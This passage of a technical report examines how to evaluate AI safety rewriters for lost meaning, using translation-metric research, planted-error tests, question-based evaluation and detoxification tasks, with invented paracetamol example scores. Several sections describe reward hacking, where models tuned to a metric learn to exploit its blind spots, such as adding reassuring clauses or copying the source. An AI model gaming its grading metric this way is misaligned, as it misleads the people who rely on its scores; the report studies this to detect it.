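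### A planted-error test for safety rewrites

A team can build its own challenge set from original replies in which judges have already marked each unit "keep" or "remove". For each reply, someone writes several damaged versions with one error each, plus two controls. A second person should check them all, since automatic swaps can produce odd phrases like "male offspring".

Take the paracetamol reply again, with a slightly stronger last sentence:

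> Adults can take up to eight 500mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours. If you weigh under 50kg, you may need less. Never take them with cold remedies that also contain paracetamol.

The policy allows ordinary medical information, so every unit should stay. The scores in the table are invented, but a metric that rewards copying might produce similar ones.

| Version | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
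| Unchanged copy | Nothing | 98 |
| Deleted number | "Up to eight 500mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours" becomes "paracetamol tablets up to the daily limit" | 91 |
| Weakened warning | "Never take them with" becomes "Be careful with" | 93 |
| Dropped exception | The sentence about people under 50kg is gone | 86 |
| Swapped entity | The cold remedies to avoid now contain "ibuprofen" | 95 |
| General advice | The whole reply becomes "Painkillers can be harmful if you misuse them. A pharmacist can tell you more." | 30 |
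| Control: faithful paraphrase | "The most an adult should take in 24 hours is eight 500mg tablets of paracetamol, or possibly less for someone under 50kg. Don't combine them with any cold remedy containing paracetamol." | 84 |

The easy comparison, as in DEMETR, sets each of the five damaged versions against the unchanged copy. All five score below the copy's 98, so the metric passes. The hard comparison, as in ACES, sets them against the faithful paraphrase, which scores 84 although it has lost no meaning. Only the general advice scores below 84, so the metric ranks one pair correctly and four incorrectly, and τ is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6.

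With the general advice in place of the empty text, z is (98 − 95)/(98 − 30) = 0.04 for the swapped drug and (98 − 84)/(98 − 30) = 0.21 for the paraphrase, so this metric penalises harmless rewording nearly five times as much as a warning about the wrong medicine. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal and Farinhas, 2024) found that real metrics also have trouble with faultless texts. They often overestimated or underestimated quality when tested on recognising translations in which people had marked no errors.

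The second control is a correct removal, which needs a policy that bars something. If the policy bars dose figures, a correct rewrite would be:

> People under 50kg may need a lower dose of paracetamol than other adults. Never take it with cold remedies that also contain paracetamol.

This should score about as well as the faithful paraphrase under the first policy. It should also score higher than a version that keeps the dose but drops the warning about cold remedies. BLEU ranked those two in the wrong order when its reference was the unedited original. For this control, the LLM judge's prompt has to include the policy, and other metrics have to use the edited reference.

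### Scoring the test

For each type of error, the team should report how often the damaged version scored lower in the easy comparison and in the hard one, counting ties as failures. An average over all types could hide failures on the type that matters most. *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small models that could run on a laptop found serious errors in English–German translations. A fine-tuned model with a billion parameters reached an MCC of 0.77 on one test set, but models with 0.6 billion parameters, though otherwise usable, tended to miss wrong names and numbers. About 200 replies per type would be reasonable. At a detection rate of 90%, that gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 13 for 20 replies.

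If the metric will screen live traffic, the team should also test it at the planned cut-off. At a cut-off of 90, the metric in the example would flag the dropped exception and the general advice, miss the other three errors, and wrongly flag the paraphrase. A judge that lists losses should get credit only for naming the right unit, because otherwise it could pass by reporting every unit as lost.

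Running an LLM judge a second time without the original reply is a useful check on the test, as a kind of sentinel. Nothing in the version with the dropped exception should reveal that a sentence is missing, so the judge should do no better than chance when choosing between it and the unchanged copy. If it does much better, the planted errors probably leave clues, such as an awkward join, and the test is partly measuring fluency.

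A metric that passed all this could still fail in use. The planted errors come one at a time, are clear-cut, and are of types that someone thought of in advance. A real rewriter might soften six sentences slightly, so that no single change looks serious, or move a condition so that it applies to the wrong drug. DEMETR's sentences had between 15 and 25 words, and one wrong number probably changes the score much less in a 600-word reply. If the same language model plants the errors and judges them, it may find its own errors unusually easy to recognise. A rewriter tuned to score well on the metric may also make kinds of errors that nobody planted.

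A detection rate on planted errors also doesn't show how many damaged rewrites the metric will miss in practice, because that depends on which errors the rewriter makes and how often. ACES suggests a partial remedy. Amrhein and colleagues made some of its examples by taking real mistakes from translation systems and correcting them by hand. A safety team can do the same with losses its human judges have found, restoring the missing or altered unit and checking whether the metric scores the repaired rewrite higher. If the metric catches 95% of planted errors but 60% of real ones, the team should rely on the 60% figure and rewrite the planted errors to look more like the real ones. Even 60% may be too high, since it covers only the losses the judges noticed.

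## What happens when a system is tuned to the metric that grades it

If developers use a metric to build a system as well as to test it, the system can end up making more of the errors that the metric doesn't detect, because those errors don't lower its score. The scores then rise faster than the quality they are supposed to measure.

### Reward, filter and selector

A metric can be used as a training reward. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained translation models this way, using texts that had no reference translations. The model writes eight translations of each sentence, and the metric scores each one. Training then makes the translations that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

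A metric can also filter training data. In a second experiment, the same team sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained a model on these translations as if people had written them. Filtering is so common that the WMT25 organisers published CometKiwi scores for most of their recommended training texts.

The third use leaves the model unchanged and selects among its outputs. The simplest method is reranking:

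1. The model writes N candidates.
2. A reference-free metric scores each candidate against the source.
3. The system delivers the candidate with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, compares the candidates with each other instead:

1. The model writes N candidates.
2. A reference-based metric u scores each candidate c, using every other candidate c′ in turn as the reference.
3. The system averages those scores, giving U(c) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ u(c, c′).
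4. It delivers the candidate with the highest average.

MBR favours whatever most candidates have in common, so it filters out one-off mistakes but keeps shared ones. If six of eight rewrites of the paracetamol reply drop the warning about cold remedies, the two that include it look like outliers.

### The errors that selection finds

Selecting translations for high scores can also expose a metric's weaknesses. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR to show that COMET was weak on numbers and names. According to *In the Blind*, which summarises their work, COMET selected untranslated copies of the source and translations with corrupted numbers when the pool of candidates was large enough. A translation system seldom produces such errors in a single attempt, so the weakness matters little until someone samples many candidates.

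*In the Blind* describes an accidental case of a similar problem. The project needed machine translations good enough to serve as references at WMT26, so it produced up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents and selected one by combining the rankings from MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language detector then labelled 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, where the detector mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the rest were fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

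One document was film dialogue to be translated into Kazakh. A Russian version got a MetricX error score of 1.65, while the best Kazakh version got 2.58 (lower is better). The Russian version also came first on CometKiwi and on xCOMET, a metric related to COMET that marks errors, so it would have won under any weighting of the three metrics. MBR reduced the number of wrong-language documents only to 87, partly because several candidates in the same wrong language raised each other's scores.

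When a model learns to exploit such a weakness during training, researchers call it reward hacking. Liu and colleagues show the rewards MetricX would have given to faulty outputs for one English sentence about safety in gymnastics, which the model was supposed to translate into Chinese. Scores run from −25 to 0, and higher is better. A Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08. A Chinese translation that added a clause about athletes not having to worry about safety scored −2.05, the best of the faulty versions. In some language pairs, models trained on such rewards ended up repeating the source sentence.

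Some metrics have weaknesses that others lack. In a test by Kocmi and colleagues, a large version of CometKiwi scored copies of the source 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for human references.

For a safety rewriter, copying the source is less of a problem, because a harmful copy should get a low safety score. The added clause is more worrying, because a rewriter could learn to pad its replies with reassuring sentences if they raise the safety score without lowering the similarity score.

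### First by machine, eighth by people

Tuning systems to a metric can distort a whole ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the WMT25 entries before the human evaluation by combining automatic metrics. For most language pairs, they used xCOMET, MetricX-24, CometKiwi and two LLM judges. They warned that some systems had been optimised for these metrics, and cited Kovacs and colleagues (2024) on how this inflates scores.

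Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people later evaluated. Its developers had trained it with rewards from a larger version of xCOMET and from an LLM judge based on DeepSeek V3. In English–Japanese, human judges gave it 79.9 out of 100, compared with 85.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and placed it between 8th and 12th of 19 entries, including the human translation. In English–Icelandic, it came fifth with 63.2, more than 14 points behind Gemini.

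The system fell even further in Egyptian Arabic, but that result is poor evidence about tuning because so many systems wrote in the wrong variety of Arabic. But it tied for first in English–Korean and was the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs, so some of the gain from tuning may have been real. We can't tell how much from the rankings, because they don't include the same model without the tuning.

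The English–Czech scores show how the five metrics divided:

| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 | Shy |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 | Shy |
| MetricX-24 | −5.5 | −6.2 | Shy |
| LLM judge, GPT-4.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | Gemini |
| LLM judge, Command A | 83.7 | 83.8 | Gemini |
| Human judges | 87.1 | 88.7 | Gemini |

All three metrics trained on human ratings put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead, although only xCOMET is closely related to one of its known rewards. Both LLM judges' results matched the human judgments, but by a narrow margin, and the combined ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

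### Leaving out the tuned systems

Lavie and colleagues tested how this tuning affects the metrics. They recalculated the metrics' system-level agreement with human judges using only systems that had probably not been tuned to a metric, mainly general language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Probably untuned systems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
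| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |

COMET-22 improved, as expected for a metric that systems are often tuned to. chrF and GPT-4.1 barely changed, which suggests that the smaller set of systems was not simply easier to rank.

The sentinel gained the most, although developers have little reason to tune a translator to it. This is probably because tuning to one metric trained on WMT's human ratings produces text that other metrics trained on those ratings also score too highly. The analysis can't confirm this, because removing systems also changed the mix of systems being compared.

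### Choosing the best of several rewrites

Suppose a safety layer writes five versions of the paracetamol reply. It scores each for similarity to the original and for safety, averages the two scores, and sends the version with the highest average. The policy allows ordinary medical information, so the rewrite should keep everything in the original.

| Rewrite | Human score for kept content | Similarity | Safety | Average of similarity and safety |
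|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 90 | 84 |
| B | 70 | 69 | 93 | 81 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 92 | 81 |
| D | 55 | 81 | 99 | 90 |
| E | 60 | 52 | 96 | 74 |

The similarity metric is right on average, since its scores for the five rewrites and the human scores both have a mean of 70. But the layer sends rewrite D instead of A, a careful paraphrase. D keeps most of the original wording but replaces the dose with "the usual dose" and "under 50kg" with "very light", which raises its safety score and barely lowers its similarity score. The team therefore records 81 for preserved meaning when the human score is 55, below the 70 that a random choice would give on average.

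This example is deliberately harsh. Selection usually improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. Suppose the true quality of the rewrites has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 6, and the metric adds a random error with a standard deviation of 8. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10, and 36% of their variance comes from true quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed, then for every 10 points by which the top-scoring rewrite beats the mean score, its true quality is on average only 3.6 points above the mean.

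| Rewrites sampled | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 80.3 | 73.7 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 87.7 | 76.4 | 11.3 |
| 64 | 93.4 | 78.4 | 15.0 |

Increasing the pool from 16 candidates to 64 raises the score by 5.8 points but the quality by only 2.1. This calculation is optimistic in that it treats the metric's errors as random. If the metric consistently overrates vague warnings, a larger pool gives the layer more of them to choose from.

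The safety score can have the same problem. If the safety checker misses some kind of harmful content, sampling more rewrites makes it more likely that one of them contains that content and scores well. A team should therefore recheck for residual harm in the rewrites the layer sends.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Many teams hold out a metric, which means keeping it away from training and selection and using it only for the final evaluation. Lavie and colleagues warn developers against evaluating a system with any metric that played a role in its training. But a held-out metric helps only if its errors are different. In the example with 16 rewrites, the selecting metric overstates the winner by 11.3 points. A second metric with errors of the same size will overstate it by

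ρ × 11.3

where ρ is the correlation between the two metrics' errors. If ρ is 0, the second metric is unbiased. If ρ is 0.7, it still overstates the winner by 7.9 points, and its agreement with the first metric looks like confirmation.

Pombal and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 and called it metric interference. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, selecting outputs with the metric that later grades them, or a related one, can severely distort the scores of individual texts and reduce the scores' agreement with human judgments. The English–Czech scores are consistent with this, since CometKiwi and MetricX would have been weak held-out metrics for a system trained on xCOMET.

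A system tuned to one metric is better evaluated with a metric from another family. Liu and colleagues used MetricX in their reward, so they also evaluated their models with a version of BLEU and with Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. For one model, average BLEU rose from 17.3 to 19.5 and the Gemini score from 57 to 67, so it is unlikely that the model had only learned to raise its MetricX score. For another model translating into English, MetricX improved from −6.18 to −5.84 while BLEU fell from 29.2 to 28.6. That drop could be a real loss of quality or just different wording, and only a closer reading of the translations could show which.

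LLM judges also stop being independent once developers use them as rewards, as in the training of Shy-hunyuan-MT. The judge that evaluates a safety rewriter's output should at least be a different model from the one that writes or selects the rewrites.

Averaging several metrics helps less than you might expect. In the example, averaging three metrics would reduce the overstatement from 11.3 points to 5.0 if their errors were independent, but only to 9.7 if their errors correlated at 0.7. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first under WMT25's combination of five metrics, and *In the Blind* found that combining three metrics matched human rankings of systems slightly less well than MetricX alone (a rank correlation of 0.26 against 0.29).

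Checks for specific faults have a better record. *In the Blind* subtracted a penalty from any candidate that the detector placed in the wrong language, and the number of such documents fell to zero. Liu and colleagues changed their reward to

r = −25 if the language is wrong, and MetricX + 20 × F1 otherwise

Here F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. Added words lower its precision, and missing words lower its recall. This created a new weakness because words copied from the source match perfectly. The team therefore had to add a check for mixed languages. For safety rewrites, a program could check that every number, drug name and negation that should be kept is still there. This would have rejected rewrite D, but it would miss a softened warning that contains none of them.

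Even with the language problem fixed, selecting translations by metric still lowered human scores. The final selector in *In the Blind* relied mainly on MetricX, and people then scored its choices at WMT26. Its choices scored within about two points of the six strongest entries when they came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points behind them when they came from a smaller open model. Gemini's own entry scored almost the same on both groups of texts, so the texts where the selector chose a smaller model were no harder. *In the Blind* estimates that always choosing GPT-5.5 or Gemini would have raised the average score from about 76 to 81.

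Only human judgments revealed that loss, so a team needs some even when every automatic score looks good. People should judge the rewrites the layer sends, because metrics have more trouble telling good candidates apart. The team should sample those rewrites at random rather than by automatic score. WMT25 used its automatic ranking to decide which systems people would evaluate, so a tuned system could take the place of a better one. If human scores for the sent rewrites have a standard deviation of 20, a random sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 4 points, small enough to detect an overstatement of 11. The team should repeat the check whenever it retrains the rewriter or samples more candidates, since either can change the size of the overstatement.

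## Whether a reader can still use the rewritten answer

Human judges can measure how much meaning a rewrite loses, but readers don't need all of that meaning equally. Suppose a reply about paracetamol has nine harmless units, three with the usual advice on dose, weight and cold remedies, and six about the drug's history. Deleting the history damages 67% of the units, yet someone with a headache loses nothing they needed. If the rewriter instead deletes only the figure "eight" from the dose advice, it damages 11% of the units, but the reply no longer answers the question. Lost use is the difference between what a reader can do with the original and with the rewrite.

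Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, show how much lost meaning and lost usefulness can differ. They had seven copies of a language model play a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which players exchange messages before moving their armies. Some players wrote in English and the others in German, French or Arabic, with a translation model translating the messages between them.

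The translators turned "disarmament" into "armament" 46 times. Across 75 games, this error had almost no correlation with scores from a reference-free COMET metric (0.08), but games with more of it had more failed orders (0.32) and more clashes between armies (0.34). Useless phrases such as "here is the translation" correlated strongly with lower metric scores (−0.93) but hardly at all with failed orders (0.03). The five translation models also differed in other ways, so the armament error may not have caused the failures.

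A simpler experiment by the same team used 360 short English texts, each about one person. Native speakers of Arabic, Russian and Romanian read translations and counted the people. EuroLLM 22B narrowly had the highest metric score in all three languages, but readers of its translations counted correctly only 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for Gemma 3 12B. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of asylum applications that failed because of this kind of error, where a translation had turned "I" into "we".

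### Evaluation by questions

One way to measure lost use is to check which questions a reader can still answer:

1. Write questions that the source answers.
2. Answer each question from the source alone, then from the output alone.
3. Compare each pair of answers and average the results.

As a formula, with n questions and a function ρ that measures how well two answers match:

score = (1/n) Σ ρ(answer from output, answer from source)

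Researchers tried this on machine translation in the 1990s, but writing questions and checking answers by hand took too much work. Language models can now do both. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) presents TREQA, a system that writes questions from the source, a reference or both. It can also compare the competing translations first and write questions about their differences.

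The model often copied its "correct" answers from whichever translation came first, so TREQA discards those answers and generates new ones from the source or reference. A trained metric then scores each pair of answers from 1 to 5 for how well they match.

Experts chose the better of two translations of a literary paragraph in 180 test cases. With a reference translation, TREQA's best version agreed with the experts in 65.0% of cases, compared with 62.2% for COMET and 52.2% for chrF. Without one, its best result was 57.8%, compared with 55.6% for xCOMET. Guessing would give 50%, and the lead over COMET is only five cases. On another set of novels, an LLM judge that marked errors beat TREQA in all three language pairs. TREQA is therefore competitive with other metrics but not clearly better, though its advantage is that it shows which question failed.

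*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) is for people who can't read the translation. A model first lists the facts in an English sentence, and a classifier removes any that the sentence doesn't support. Llama 3 70B then writes roughly three questions. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and Llama answers the questions from both the original sentence and the back-translation. Checking a safety rewrite needs no back-translation, which removes one source of error.

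On COVID-19 texts with planted errors, the answers overlapped by 0.815 on average after a spelling mistake and by 0.496 after a change of meaning. The gap was much smaller for real errors in biomedical translations, where the overlap was 0.736 for the mildest category and 0.688 for critical errors.

Ki and colleagues also simulated a user deciding whether to accept each biomedical translation. AskQE's decisions matched those implied by expert error marks 75.75% of the time, compared with 63.77% for xCOMET and 59.57% for MetricX. But a crude rule with a threshold of five mismatched answers reached 74.19%. The texts had only 3.4 questions on average, so this rule must accept nearly every translation. Most of the translations were therefore probably acceptable, and AskQE may be only slightly better than no check at all.

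AskQE also had trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". A safety rewriter that softens "never" to "be careful" makes a similar change, so a team should write questions about how strong a warning is as well as what it is about.

### What people could answer

The closest evidence from human readers comes from text simplification, where the rewrite is in the same language as the original. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) gave 112 native English speakers passages from news articles. Each passage had 11 versions: the original, one simplified by a person and nine simplified by automatic systems. The readers answered multiple-choice questions, 180 in all for each version, and could also say that the passage didn't support an answer.

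Readers answered 78.3% of questions correctly from the originals, 76.1% from the best system's versions and 20.5% from the worst system's, which deleted and invented a lot of content. Without that outlier, the correlation between a system's BERTScore against the originals and its readers' accuracy was −0.38. Eight systems are too few to show that greater similarity to the original harms comprehension, but BERTScore clearly did not predict what readers understood here.

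*Ouvia* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) studied machine translation in 1,738 exchanges between English and Portuguese speakers. The sender recorded a request of 40 to 60 words, for example to a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated it. A Portuguese speaker answered up to ten questions from the translation. A bilingual checker marked the answers and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The sender then saw these results and rated the translation's usability from 1 to 5, combining satisfaction, trust and willingness to use it.

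The share of correct answers correlated with usability at 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the checker's quality score and 0.49 for the best automatic metric. The advantage was greatest for good translations. In the top third by quality score, going from the lowest to the highest share of correct answers went with a rise of 3.06 points in usability, compared with at most 1.35 points for any automatic metric. This matters for safety rewriters because their output usually reads well.

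The senders didn't speak Portuguese, though, so their ratings depended heavily on the results they had just seen. Attanasio and colleagues point out that the senders also saw the quality score, which predicted their ratings less well. But a list of wrong answers is easier for a layperson to interpret than a score of 72. The study measured whether people would rely on a translation, but didn't test whether anyone could use it to get the right medicine.

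### Five questions about paracetamol

Someone who asks how much paracetamol an adult can take might need answers to these five questions. The original reply is the usual three sentences, and the rewrite is "Follow the recommended dose of paracetamol."

| Question | Original reply | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| How many 500mg tablets can an adult take in 24 hours? | Eight at most | No answer |
| Is the limit the same for someone who weighs 45kg? | It may be lower | No answer |
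| Can I also take a cold remedy that contains paracetamol? | No | No answer |
| Is there a limit I should stay within? | Yes | Yes |
| How long should I wait between doses? | No answer | No answer |

The original answers four questions and the rewrite answers one of those, so 75% of the answers are lost. The original doesn't answer the question about waiting between doses, so the rewriter didn't cause that gap.

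This rewrite would also get a low similarity score, but the two methods give conflicting results for the two better rewrites below. One replaces "eight" with "the recommended number of" and copies everything else. The other is the faithful paraphrase from the planted-error test, which begins "The most an adult should take in 24 hours is eight 500mg tablets". Word overlap here is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

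| Rewrite | Word overlap | Answers lost | Tablet limit still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vague sentence | 0.06 | 3 of 4 | No |
| Copy without the figure | 0.92 | 1 of 4 | No |
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.44 | 0 of 4 | Yes |

Word overlap gives the copy a much higher score than the paraphrase, although the user can't learn from the copy how many tablets to take. An embedding metric would probably narrow the gap, but in DEMETR the scores from such metrics barely changed when numbers were wrong.

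The share of lost answers can make a serious failure look mild, because a reply that loses only 25% of the answers may still fail to answer what the user asked. Evaluators should therefore mark the user's original question and report separately how often the rewrite still answers it. They should also count wrong answers separately from missing ones, since a reader may check the packet if a figure is missing but has no reason to if it is wrong.

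### Where the questions can fail

A rewrite can pass every question and still have lost something important that no question covered. Fernandes and colleagues found cases where TREQA's questions missed the error or even repeated it. To reduce this risk, evaluators can write at least one question for every kept unit before they see the rewrite, then add more after comparing the two texts. If they are comparing several rewriters, they should test all of them on the added questions too.

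Factual questions also miss tone. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), between 10.3% and 12.2% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that scored in the top quarter on a metric failed a checklist for successful communication. The published examples were accurate but used the wrong level of politeness, for instance in Korean. A rewriter could similarly turn a kind reply to a frightened person into a cold one without changing a fact. For replies like that, some questions should be about tone, and people should probably answer them.

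Another objection is that a language model may answer from memory. Its training data mentions paracetamol many times, so it could answer "eight" after being given only the vague rewrite, which would hide the loss. TREQA prompts the model to copy a short passage from the text, but Fernandes and colleagues still found answers that the text didn't support. A program can reject any answer whose supporting quotation isn't in the rewrite. Evaluators can also change "eight" to "seven" in a test copy and see whether the model's answer changes.

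Human readers have background knowledge too, and someone who already knows the limit loses less when the rewrite omits it. But a person who asks how much to take probably doesn't know it.

The objection most specific to safety rewriting is that some questions should become unanswerable. Evaluators can handle this by marking each question "keep" or "remove", as they do with units. Under the policy that bars dose figures, they mark the question about the number of tablets "remove", and a rewrite that answers it has residual harm. The original also answers three other questions, which still count. The vague sentence answers one of these three, so it loses 67%, while the copy without the figure loses nothing. The faithful paraphrase was the best rewrite under the permissive policy, but under this one it reveals the dose.

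An answer of "unanswerable" is also an unreliable sign that a rewrite lost meaning. In the simplification study, readers chose it for 12% to 14% of questions even when a person had written the text, often because the answer required an inference. The originals therefore need testing too, with different readers, because anyone who has read an original may remember the answers. If one group answers 78% of the kept questions correctly from the originals and another answers 60% from the rewrites, the loss is 18 percentage points, or 23% of the score on the originals.

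Replacing the readers with a model saves money but gives a coarser result. When Agrawal and Carpuat gave a question-answering model the same test, its ranking of the nine systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.84, but it couldn't reliably separate systems that were close. An automatic metric that also generated its own questions reached a correlation of at most 0.40. This evidence suggests that a team should put human effort into the questions first and let a model do some of the answering.

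### Asking a judge which reply is more helpful

It would be easier to show an LLM judge both replies and ask which one helps the user more. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the WMT test that comes closest to this. Models answered open-ended requests, such as writing a news article about a new shopping complex. People rated 46 answers from each of 16 models in each of ten languages, scoring instruction following, naturalness and coherence from 1 to 7. LLM judges then rated the same answers with the same instructions.

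GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 ranked 95% of model pairs in the same order as people did. For single answers, the best agreement was only 0.57, on a measure that also counts ties. In translation, too, judges were much better at comparing systems than at assessing individual texts.

None of the three criteria measures whether an answer is correct or useful. A paracetamol reply that kept the dose but lost both warnings could get full marks on all of them. The summarisation part of the task is more relevant because people also rated coverage, which is how much of the important content a summary included. The best judges' rankings matched people's on 91% of pairs of models overall, but no judge scored above 0.50 on coverage in single summaries. GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries from several models. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' good system rankings may partly reflect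 features of the text that have little to do with the criteria.

WMT26's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) calls for models to give "helpful and natural" answers to open-ended questions, but it has no separate task for LLM judges.

Judges can also have biases that matter when an original and its rewrite differ in length or style. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 LLM judges it tested, though the older bias towards answers in a particular position had almost disappeared. Earlier research summarised in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that judges tend to favour longer text. A judge with that tendency would overestimate the loss when a rewriter correctly shortens a reply, and underestimate it when a rewriter replaces a warning with longer reassurance.

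A team can test whether length biases its judge by having it compare the original reply with a padded copy that adds no information, and with a shorter paraphrase that keeps all the information. If the judge rates either version as clearly more or less helpful than the original, length is probably affecting its other verdicts too.

Judges may also prefer text from their own model family. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own text may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that adjusted for quality and still found a family bias, and other work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. If the judge and the rewriter come from one family and the original reply from another, this bias could hide part of the loss. A judge from a third family is safer, though it could still behave like one of the other two. Questions with fixed answers, such as the number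 of tablets, reduce this bias because a familiar style doesn't change whether the reply contains the answer.

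## What has been measured on safety rewriters themselves

Most of the evidence so far comes from translation and text simplification. Researchers who tested safety rewriters directly usually focused more on how safe the rewrites were than on what meaning they lost. Detoxification researchers have done the most to measure that loss, collecting thousands of human judgments on whether a rewrite still means the same as the original.

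### How ParaDetox collects rewrites

Detoxification researchers collect examples of good rewrites with a method called ParaDetox. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, describe its three steps:

1. A person rewrites a toxic sentence politely while keeping its main content, or skips it if that is impossible.
2. Someone checks that the two sentences mean the same.
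3. Someone checks that the new sentence is not offensive.

Rewriting the texts in these datasets is easier than real safety rewriting because annotators could skip texts. For Hindi, a researcher judged that only 1,007 of 2,328 posts could be detoxified. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, report that a Japanese annotator went through 3,488 sentences to get 600 rewrites, mostly because the other sentences contained only abuse. Scores on these datasets therefore describe how rewriters perform on texts with something worth keeping, whereas a safety layer has to deal with whatever its checker flags.

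The collectors tried to prevent unintended loss. In 2025 they told annotators to delete words only as a last resort. For Hebrew, people corrected a language model's rewrites and checked for over-softening, missing content, new information and imprecise synonyms. These errors correspond closely to the weakened, missing, added and altered units in L.

Even careful human rewrites usually change something, though. A language model rated the 600 French ones and found the same content in only 10.8%, a slight change of tone in 61.6%, reduced emotional intensity in 24.3% and lost content in 3.3%. Reduced intensity may be harmless in an insult, but it could matter in a complaint, where the anger shows how serious the problem is.

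### A product of three scores

TextDetox, the detoxification shared task, covered nine languages in 2024 and 15 in 2025. According to PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, the automatic score in the first year had three parts, each between 0 and 1. A classifier estimated the probability that the rewrite was non-toxic. The similarity score compared embeddings of the original and the rewrite. The fluency score was chrF, with a human rewrite as the reference. The joint score, J, multiplies the three for each text and averages the results:

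J = (1/n) Σ (non-toxicity × similarity × fluency)

Multiplying makes it hard to win by doing only one thing well. A harmless sentence on another subject gets a low similarity score, for example, which pulls down the product. But J doesn't show which part was low. These three invented rewriters have the same J for opposite reasons:

| Rewriter | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
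| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Rewriter A loses meaning, B leaves toxic wording in and C writes badly. If B's developers raised its non-toxicity to 0.95 while its similarity fell to 0.75, J would rise to 0.64. The leaderboard would show progress, although B would lose much more of the content.

Publishing the average of each part helps, but those averages don't determine J. Suppose two rewriters each handle two texts with perfect fluency. The first scores 1.0 for non-toxicity and 0.4 for similarity on one text, and the reverse on the other, so its J is 0.40. The second scores 1.0 on both measures for one text and 0.4 on both for the other, so its J is 0.58. Both average 0.7 for non-toxicity and 0.7 for similarity.

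### Asking people whether the meaning survived

The 2024 organisers used J during the competition but based the final ranking on human judgments. According to *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025), the judges were native speakers who assessed the output of 20 systems on 100 toxic sentences in each language, producing 16,600 human-scored pairs of originals and rewrites. For each pair, they decided which text was more toxic, whether the rewrite was fluent, partly fluent or not fluent, and whether it kept the meaning of the original.

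The question about meaning allowed only a yes or no answer. That is reasonable for a short rude sentence, which often makes a single point, but it would be too crude for a chatbot reply. A judge would probably answer "no" both for a paracetamol reply that lost one figure and for one that lost everything.

Protasov and colleagues used these judgments to test automatic scores. In all nine languages, the 2024 version of J matched the human judgments less closely than two newer versions did. Part of the problem was chrF, which penalises paraphrases and had almost no correlation with human fluency ratings in five languages, including English.

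The results for meaning were more surprising. The old method had compared the rewrite only with the toxic original. The new one also uses a human rewrite as a reference:

similarity = 0.4 × cos(original, rewrite) + 0.6 × cos(rewrite, reference)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The old method still agreed best with the judges in five of the nine languages. Protasov and colleagues suspect that judges favoured rewrites that stayed close to the original. Another likely reason is that detoxification should remove only the offensive tone, so a good rewrite keeps nearly all the meaning. A safety layer that has to remove a dose or an instruction must also remove some of the meaning, so the reference would probably be more useful there.

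### A translation metric under another name

In 2025, Dementieva and colleagues replaced chrF in TextDetox's evaluation with xCOMET-lite, a smaller version of the translation metric xCOMET, and gave it the original, the rewrite and the human reference. They used its output as the fluency score, although xCOMET predicts overall translation quality, including whether the translation keeps the meaning. Meaning therefore counts twice in the 2025 joint score, and a fluent sentence with missing content may get a low "fluency" score.

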